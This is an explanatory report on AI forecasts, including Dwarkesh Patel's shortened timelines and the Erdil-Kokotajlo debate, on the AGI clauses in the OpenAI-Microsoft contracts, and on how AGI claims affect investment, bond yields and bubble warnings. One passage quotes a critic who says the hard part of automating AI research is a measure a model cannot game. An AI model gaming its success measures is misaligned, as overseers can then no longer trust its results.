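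In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician who posts as @littmath that within five years AI could produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a cost of $100,000 or less each. He got three-to-one odds, so he needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, came in November 2026, with most of the five years left. The bet may not be formally over, because several people told Planned Obsolescence that models still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone.

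The optimists were too optimistic about jobs and about AI that is better than people at everything, while sceptics and some optimists expected too little on problems with checkable answers. The models' uneven abilities explain much of this. AI can solve a famous problem with only the abilities that problem requires, but a forecast that it will do "all jobs" fails if a single important ability is late. Revenue fits neither pattern neatly. Planned Obsolescence scored its forecasts for 2025 and found them somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about AI companies' revenue. Customers were evidently willing to pay for models that couldn't do a whole job.

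### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the more careful sceptics of short timelines. He once gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term". Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

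On 13 November he announced that he had changed his mind. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel more than anything else. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold medals at the mathematics olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but points out that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

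He then argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely for the ideas a proof might bring. An AI company is happy with any change that makes training cheaper or a model smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Trying thousands of small ideas and combining findings from neighbouring fields would therefore be very valuable. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

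Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up research. Besides METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, he mentions Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the 10 percent of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence than Anthropic's because it measures how much researchers used the agents, not what they discovered.

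Patel did not change his opinion of current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that they are still worse than people at almost everything, and he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that "can't be my video editor". He gives a much earlier date than before because he now thinks a narrow system that is very good at AI research could invent whatever current models lack, including the ability to learn on the job. One year might then bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

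The argument depends on whether AI research has good enough measures of success. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied on X that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel answers that several measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that advances aimed at one measure often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, and it also proved good at generating images.

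That is a good answer about training methods, where better prediction of text has been a dependable guide for years. It is less convincing about judgement and learning on the job, which he thinks models lack. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations also supports Wu, because designing an evaluation requires deciding what to measure. Patel's new date could still be right, but the mathematical results support the first step of his argument much better than the last.

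### Erdil's longer forecast

Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel interviewed two people who disagree about that last step. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he thinks it equally likely to come before or after. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

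Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mostly over a software-only singularity, a loop in which AI keeps improving AI with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will more likely than not go far. Erdil expects it to stall sooner, and gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will make about ten years' progress in six months at some point in the next three years. He doesn't rule this out but considers the evidence so far too thin for high confidence.

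Erdil's position has been fairly steady. In 2025 he gave about a 30 percent chance to the full automation of remote work within ten years, which is roughly consistent with a median of 2040. Patel's views shifted a lot over the same months, but Erdil's seem to have shifted much less, because he doubts that success at well-defined problems will carry over into a self-sustaining loop.

Time may settle their disagreement less clearly than expected. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50 percent. If such AI doesn't arrive by then, Erdil will score at least log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.7 bits, higher than Kokotajlo, which is less than a sceptic could gain from Amodei's forecast about code. If it does arrive, Kokotajlo will score at least 1.3 bits higher than Erdil.

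Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and robots that can do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These predictions are bold, given that his median forecast for full automation is thirteen years later. They also involve learning something new and handling the physical world, which sceptics say models are bad at.

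## AGI in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, valuable rights in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed. Leaving AGI undefined was therefore much riskier for them than for a forecaster, who risks little more than an argument later.

### A licence that stopped short of AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In an announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, but that building a product to pay for it would change its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would get no such rights to AGI itself. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, this was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI.

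The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the definition in OpenAI's charter with "systems" changed to "a system". The change may have been accidental, but it makes the definition harder to meet, because a collection of specialised programs would no longer qualify.

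GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future OpenAI models if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to those models by applying a definition as vague as the charter's.

Microsoft probably accepted this because AGI seemed remote. In an internal discussion in early 2018, which GeekWire quotes, Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, said he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI the year before. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make money mainly from Azure, its cloud computing business.

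### A hundred billion dollars

The two companies made a new agreement in 2023, after ChatGPT's success. In December 2024, The Information reported that under this agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had built systems that could earn enough to pay its earliest investors, including Microsoft, the maximum they could receive, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition was added to a definition like the charter's, so a system would have had to meet both. OpenAI was heading for a loss of about $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

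The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a condition for repaying investors than as a theory of intelligence. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and profits above the caps were to go to the nonprofit. In a 2023 passage that Willison reproduces, the finance columnist Matt Levine joked that OpenAI might build a benign superintelligence, hand its investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to working for humanity. Under the $100 billion condition, OpenAI could not part with its investors until its technology was capable of generating enough profit to pay them.

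Evidence from the trial supports this reading. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, describes a Microsoft memo from January 2023 that gave the company a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Most of the $100 billion was therefore probably Microsoft's own money. The target was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI met it. Leaving inflation out,

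target after n increases = $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ

After four increases, the target would be about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold rose with it, the threshold would roughly double in four years, even if no one changed their view of what intelligence is.

Profit is a poor measure of AGI in other ways too. A company could earn $100 billion over many years from useful but narrow software, while a real AGI might earn far less if several rivals had one and competed on price. A profit test is attractive because accountants can check it, but the reported wording weakens that advantage by referring to the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI could have argued that its systems had this ability years before they earned the profits, and Microsoft could have replied that only the profits would prove it.

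### Who wanted a declaration

Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI to keep its most valuable technology to itself or sell it to Microsoft's competitors. The power to do so gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations even if it was never used. Microsoft had reason to oppose a declaration because it had built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He said it couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing resources away from its own AI teams.

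The two sides' opinions about AI matched these interests. According to OODA Loop's summary of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that such a benchmark could be reached, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Either side may have been sincere, but when Nadella complained in February 2025 about companies "self-claiming" AGI, OpenAI was Microsoft's main supplier of AI and could cut Microsoft off by making such a claim.

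Accounts conflict on how much Microsoft still had to lose. The Information's source said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, likewise told the court that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. But GeekWire describes the threat of a cutoff as lasting until October 2025. Microsoft was still trying to remove the clause that year, so it presumably had something to protect, even if only access after 2030.

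Microsoft also had a way to threaten OpenAI. Its 2019 investment made up 85 percent of the money from OpenAI's limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit business into a more ordinary for-profit company, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* puts the amount at stake at as much as $10 billion. Microsoft could put that money at risk just by withholding its consent until the deadline passed, while OpenAI would have faced a long dispute over the validity of any AGI declaration it made.

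### The expert panel

The companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it would face limits on computing power, set well above what leading models needed at the time.

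The agreement greatly reduced how much a declaration of AGI could affect Microsoft. The table compares its main terms with those that replaced them six months later. An API is the service through which other companies' software uses a model.

| | October 2025 terms, before AGI | October 2025 terms, after AGI | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclusive | Continue through 2032, apparently without exclusivity | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
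| Microsoft's rights to research | Last through 2030 | End when the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can offer its API | Azure only | Any cloud | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue | End when the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |

Microsoft would no longer lose the models in its products, but a lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so every ten percentage points paid to Microsoft would be worth about $2 billion a year. The decision also affected Microsoft's research rights, which covered OpenAI's confidential methods and models meant only for internal use. After verification, OpenAI could in principle have kept its most advanced systems from Microsoft by not releasing them.

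Under the published terms, the panel could reject a premature claim of AGI, but it could not declare AGI if OpenAI made no claim. GeekWire gives the panel a larger role, describing it as making the declaration itself.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, and Altman and Nadella did not share a definition of AGI in a joint podcast. The Decoder also complained, in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision.

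That complaint is only partly fair. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the verdict, so neither had reason to accept a panel that favoured the other. Companies often settle commercial disputes similarly, with each side choosing an arbitrator, but those arbitrators usually have a reasonably clear text to apply. If the panel had worked from the charter's definition, it would first have had to decide whether "work" meant tasks or whole jobs, and in 2025 that choice could have changed the answer. Experts still need a definition, although they can apply one to new evidence better than an accountant can.

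The panel was probably never formed. Neither company appears to have named a member in the six months before the next amendment, and OpenAI did not formally declare that it had reached AGI, so a panel would have had nothing to verify. Nobody therefore knows whether independent experts could have agreed on such a claim.

### A definition nobody could read

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion and whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's Azure. To reassure people that nothing had changed for Microsoft, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were the same as before (OpenAI, 2026).

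OpenAI and Microsoft told investors and the public that the definition of AGI had not changed, but did not say what it was. The $100 billion threshold can't have survived in quite the form that The Information described, because the October restructuring had replaced capped profits with ordinary shares, so there was no longer a maximum return for the threshold to refer to. The companies might have kept the figure by itself, gone back to the charter's wording alone, or written something new. The 2019 contract, with its definition, became public at the trial only after the clause was gone.

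### Replacing AGI with dates

The two companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a new cap on the total. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It kept its licence through 2032 but gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

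Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. Foley (2026) also read it that way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. As the table shows, verified AGI would previously have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments, but the exclusive rights were now gone anyway and the payments had a fixed end date.

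Both sides stood to gain from the April amendment. The joint statement in February had said that most API requests to OpenAI's models would have to run on Azure, even when they came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. The amendment lifted such restrictions without OpenAI having to convince a panel that it had achieved AGI. In return, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI. Microsoft lost its privileged position but could now predict its income from OpenAI. Because it owned about 27 percent of the company, it could also benefit if OpenAI sold more through other clouds. David Berry, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, added that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and also working with Anthropic.

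Dates are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI, but they don't serve the clause's original purpose, which in 2019 was to keep AGI from a commercial partner. Under the 2026 terms, if OpenAI builds AGI before the end of 2032 and sells it as a product, Microsoft will have a licence to it. The October agreement provided for "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, but the April announcement doesn't mention them.

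It doesn't mention the research rights either, so an AGI test could have remained in that part of the unpublished contract. The best public evidence that it didn't is Greg Brockman's answer to reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to Siegler, Brockman said the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger.

His answer also affects how much weight his claim about Astra deserves. If OpenAI's president had welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" a year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether OpenAI was about to invoke the clause. By September 2026 he could say it without changing what OpenAI owed Microsoft, so he no longer had that reason to exaggerate. But OpenAI also no longer had to defend such a claim before a panel of experts, against a Microsoft that stood to lose money if the panel accepted it.

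## How AGI claims affect investment

Since April 2026, declaring AGI has apparently made no difference to what OpenAI owes Microsoft. It could still affect what investors will pay for shares in OpenAI, or in the companies that build its data centres and sell it chips. Investors are paying for a chance to profit from AGI, so they have a reason to pay more if someone persuades them that the chance has grown.

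### A small chance of a very large prize

Suppose an AI company would be worth $10 trillion if it built AGI and kept the profits, and $200 billion otherwise. If investors give the first outcome a probability p and care only about the average result, then

value today = p × $10 trillion + (1 − p) × $200 billion

| Probability investors believe | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | $200 billion |
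| 1 percent | $298 billion |
| 2 percent | $396 billion |
| 4 percent | $592 billion |
| 10 percent | $1,180 billion |

Raising the estimated probability from 2 to 4 percent increases the company's value by about half, even though investors still think the company will almost certainly miss the prize. Nobody can estimate such a small probability precisely, so two careful analysts could easily disagree by two percentage points.

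A claim that AGI is near can also raise the value of an investment without changing the probability that it pays off. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year would pay $3.9 trillion today for a guaranteed $10 trillion in ten years, and $6.2 trillion for the same sum in five. If the chance of receiving the $10 trillion is 4 percent, expecting it in five years instead of ten adds about $94 billion to the investment's value today.

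Even a suspicious investor should react a little to a claim that AGI is close. Suppose a chief executive would be 90 percent likely to make the claim if it were true and 80 percent likely if it were false. The claim then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, which raises an investor's estimate from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent. In the first example, that increase is worth $24 billion.

These calculations depend heavily on the invented $10 trillion figure. With a prize of $2 trillion, going from 2 to 4 percent adds only $36 billion. The probability also has to cover both AGI arriving and this company profiting from it. OpenAI's rivals matched Astra's puzzle scores within weeks, so several companies might reach AGI at about the same time and compete away most of the profit. An announcement also moves the share price only if investors learn something new from it, which is why Tyler Cowen,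 on Marginal Revolution, expected o3 to have little effect on share prices.

### Promises that lead to more promises

Sociologists have studied how promises about other technologies attract investment and what happens once the money arrives. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that ventures depend most on promises before they have a product, because they must keep investors interested but cannot yet show that the technology is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) developed the approach further in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies it to AGI companies and explains that promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

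*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, describes the steps as a cycle. People start with a vague picture of a possible world. Funders and researchers turn it into more specific requirements, which justify a budget and a project. The project produces results, and the cycle starts again. The gap between the promise and the technology may shrink with each round, though it doesn't always.

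OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft paid for computing power, but Microsoft then wanted technology it could sell. The products succeeded, but better ones needed larger data centres, so OpenAI had to raise more money. A company that has ordered chips and leased buildings has to pay for them even if the customers it expected have not arrived. Until they do, it needs investors, and the prospect of AGI gives them a strong reason to expect much larger revenue later.

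However, a good fit doesn't show that the promise of AGI caused the investment. A company with a popular product and no interest in AGI might also borrow, build and borrow again. Goldman writes that talk of AGI helped OpenAI raise billions, and that its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". So OpenAI used the idea with customers too, but nobody knows how much money it would have raised without talk of AGI.

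Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations suddenly stop attracting people and later grow again, sometimes around a different promise. The retreat from the term AGI in the summer of 2025, followed by talk of superintelligence, looks like one of these cycles.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises like AGI, which can survive disappointment and keep investors interested for much longer than ordinary hype. A narrow promise, such as a new kind of insulin, can be tested, but a promise to transform civilisation at some unstated date is almost impossible to check.

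The paper's argument is persuasive about the vaguest promises. But the paper is theoretical and draws on selected statements by AGI's promoters, so it illustrates the idea without testing it. Many claims since 2025, such as Altman's about GPT-5 and Amodei's about code, were also easy to check. And promises that attract money may come true because of that money. The computing power that investors paid for helped produce models that have proved famous theorems, so "hype" isn't a very good description of those models.

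Talk of AGI may also redirect investment without increasing the total. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist at a digital health company, told Goldman that people promoting AGI "draw resources away from more concrete applications" that could help society sooner. He has a stake in those applications, but his point is fair, since chips used to train a general model can't be used for anything else at the same time.

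### How much money is involved

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026), published on the same site in July 2026, reported that big technology companies were expected to spend $745 billion in 2026.

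They have also promised to spend far more later. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments that those four companies and Oracle had disclosed by the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases.

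| Company or group | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $902 billion | More than $1 trillion |
| Meta | Nearly $700 billion | More than $800 billion |
| All companies counted | Nearly $2.4 trillion (four companies) | More than $3 trillion (five companies) |

The July figures come from 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, which also cites Bloomberg. The bottom row overstates the growth because the October count added Oracle. But Alphabet and Meta each committed about $100 billion more in three months, and Alphabet's total was almost eight times its level a year earlier.

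The $3 trillion is not a measure of money spent on AI, let alone of bets on AGI. Nearly half of Meta's total is for data-centre leases that haven't started, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. The $3 trillion also includes some of Meta's spending on consumer devices and what Alphabet and Amazon will pay to license content, but it leaves out existing leases and debt.

OpenAI's revenue is small by comparison. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts it at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, but that the company made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9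 billion.

A rough calculation shows what the spending has to earn. Suppose the assets bought for $745 billion last six years and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. Then

cash needed each year = $745 billion × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1⁻⁶) ≈ $171 billion

That is more than three times OpenAI's annual revenue, and it has to be left over after paying for staff and electricity. It also covers only one year's spending. But buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the figure, and OpenAI is only one of many customers. Google can also use its chips to improve search and sell advertising. The companies can therefore recover their money without AGI, but only if AI becomes a much larger business than it was in 2026.

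Nvidia's financing of OpenAI makes demand harder to judge. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems in its data centres. Nvidia's share of OpenAI's February 2026 funding round was $30 billion.

When OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips with money Nvidia invested in it, the money returns to Nvidia as revenue, and Nvidia keeps its OpenAI shares. Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay, and this works well if the customers eventually earn enough from their own customers to cover the cost. Until then, Nvidia's sales depend partly on its willingness to finance its customers. The arrangement also gives Jensen Huang two reasons to want people to believe that Astra is AGI, because this belief could increase demand for chips and the value of Nvidia's stake in OpenAI.

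### The falls of August 2025

In August 2025, a week after GPT-5's disappointing launch, Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", though he also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. If public statements can move share prices, his comment about investors should have lowered them.

A few days later, news outlets covered *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, which develops technology for networks of AI agents. The report said that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. On 19 August, Nvidia's shares fell by about 3.5 percent, and shares in Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, fell by more than 9 percent. Many journalists blamed Altman, the MIT report or both.

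The 95 percent figure has a weak basis. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. None of these was a random sample of companies. The researchers also counted a pilot as successful only if it had a measurable effect on profit, usually within months. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week could fail that test, because few companies could identify the saving in their accounts. The report itself found that many employees got good use out of ordinary chatbots that they paid for themselves.

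The report blamed the failures on tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to how a company works. Patel made the same complaint about the AI tools he used for his podcast. NANDA had an interest in this diagnosis, since it works on agents that are supposed to do better.

The timing doesn't show that either the remark or the report caused the falls. Altman's remark was public by Friday 15 August, and investors had all of Monday to react. They were also waiting for a speech on interest rates by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, on 22 August. Palantir's price had more than doubled since January, so its shareholders had large gains to protect and could have sold for many reasons. Shares rallied when Powell hinted at lower rates, although nothing about AI pilots had changed.

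The falls are at least consistent with investors looking for a reason to doubt. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told Goldman that the retreat from AGI talk was "very healthy" because markets reward execution rather than promises of "someday superintelligence". If he is right, AGI claims should do little to raise the share prices of listed companies, and matter more to private investors who are investing for the distant future.

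### What happens when a new model comes out

Many pieces of news can affect prices on a single day, but averaging over many events can isolate the effect of one kind. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They looked mainly at US government bonds, whose prices depend more directly than share prices on what investors think the future will be like. Nvidia's shares might rise because investors expect AI to transform the world or because they expect good sales next year, while a government bond pays the same in either case.

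In a simple version of the standard theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + λ − allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how much less people value an extra dollar when they are richer. If they expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. λ is the yearly chance of an event after which savings no longer matter, either because AI has killed everyone or because it has made everything abundant. Expecting either a boom or a catastrophe would therefore push interest rates up. Only greater uncertainty would push them down, because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

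Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Long-term yields (the annual return a bond offers at its current price) fell around model releases and stayed lower for weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point. To check whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the change in yields around those. They also classified each release as good or bad news about AI progress, based on whether the typical AGI forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved earlier or later.

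The table gives the probability of results at least this extreme if the releases were unrelated to yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | 15 trading days on each side | 30 trading days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9 percent | 13.2 percent |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | 0.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 97.6 percent | 74.4 percent |

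For good news, the evidence is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one, when more unrelated events affect prices. A second statistical test gave weaker results. The direction of the pattern stayed the same whichever three releases Andrews and Farboodi left out.

Share prices hardly reacted. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around the random dates, whether the news was good or bad. This supports Cowen's prediction about securities, at least for shares, although shares are so volatile that a modest effect could easily go undetected. The list of events omits the o3 release of 16 April 2025, the day Cowen wrote about, so the result doesn't test his prediction for that day. The nearest listed event is the release of GPT-4.1 two days earlier, in a month when President Trump's tariffs were unsettling all markets.

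### Why would yields fall?

In September 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* answered "No". An early version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper had found that government bond yields fell after new chatbots were released. In the simple theory, a fall means that investors expect less growth or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi instead conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because otherwise a new chatbot should have no effect on government bonds.

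The simple theory implies surprisingly large effects from a single model release. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added up the original estimates for 2023 and 2024 and found that they implied a fall of three percentage points in the yearly chance of "bliss or doom". Bond investors must then have started with an estimate of at least 3 percent a year, which would be remarkably high.

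Others think yields can fall on good news about AI. AI might enrich people who already save a lot, and they would put some of the extra money into safe bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster US growth would make government debt safer, because tax revenue would rise much more than government spending, and that investors would then accept a lower yield. Under the official rules of thumb it uses, growth 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

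According to the post, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. The 0.09-point fall it reports in ten-year bond yields over fifteen days would then require only about 0.013 points of extra growth. This is far easier to believe than a sudden loss of faith in the economy. But if investors were less worried about the government's debt, insurance against a US default should also have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

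The original study covered mostly closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the total to 23 open and 24 closed models. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. With both kinds together, there was almost no change.

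Forecasts of AGI moved in much the same way around releases of open and closed models, so if beliefs about AGI were driving yields, both kinds of release should have pushed yields in the same direction. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI, or about how much companies will have to borrow to use it. The release dates may also have coincided with other news. Andrews and Farboodi report that adding Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose main models were open, made little difference to their results, but their addition was much smaller than Björkegren's.

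Neither study tests the effect of executives' statements. A declaration of AGI gives investors an opinion about a product rather than a product to try, as a release does. Huang's post of 6 September 2026 shows how hard it would be to measure the effect of the opinion alone. It came on the Sunday before Labor Day, so investors couldn't trade US shares until Tuesday, after a long weekend of other news. Shareholders may also have found the prospect of further chip deliveries, which Revell mentions, more useful than the news about AGI.

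An AGI declaration would have to move a share price a lot for anyone to notice the effect. If the price normally varies by about 2.5 percent a day, a one-day change has to be nearly 5 percent to stand out from ordinary variation, even if there is no other news. For a company as large as Nvidia, a declaration could add or remove tens of billions of dollars in market value without the effect being clearly detectable.

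### Warnings of a bubble

In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and that the valuations of AI companies looked stretched. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier.

There were two main replies. Powell said that the leading AI companies, unlike many internet companies of the 1990s, actually had earnings. The IMF's own chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought the boom might end badly but probably wouldn't cause a financial crisis, because the companies were paying for it mostly with their own cash rather than debt.

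Events in 2026 weakened the second reply more than the first. Alphabet and Meta were still among the most profitable companies in the world, according to 凤凰网, but they were spending so much that their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had turned negative. Oracle's was already negative, and the company didn't expect it to recover until 2028. Oracle planned to reduce what it paid up front by getting suppliers to finance equipment and customers to pay in advance. A company with a long lease has to keep paying even if its customers leave, just as it would have to keep repaying a loan, so a slump would now spread further than it would have in 2025.

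The warnings are hard to judge by what happens afterwards. "The risk has increased" is compatible with prices rising for another two years. If the chance of a crash had risen from 10 to 20 percent a year, the Bank would have been right to issue a warning, but a crash in the following year would still have been unlikely.

A crash wouldn't show that the claims about AI were false. Many investors in British railways in the 1840s lost their money, though the railways worked and people used them for more than a century. Shareholders who paid too much or bought into the wrong company could be ruined even if AGI arrived on schedule. Conversely, companies could recover everything they spent by selling useful tools that nobody would call AGI.

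### What companies may tell investors

Companies speak differently about AI when they have to give figures. Mark Zuckerberg has promised general intelligence, but when Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, explained the company's spending to analysts in October 2026, she said it would support the core business and new AI projects. In filings with regulators, Alphabet valued its commitments at more than $1 trillion. Readers can compare that figure with the one in the next filing, but speeches about AGI contain no comparable figure.

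The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, wherever someone makes them. It can apply to speeches, podcasts and posts on X as well as filings, and to statements by private companies that are raising money. Filings are worded more carefully mostly because lawyers and accountants check them and executives have to sign them.

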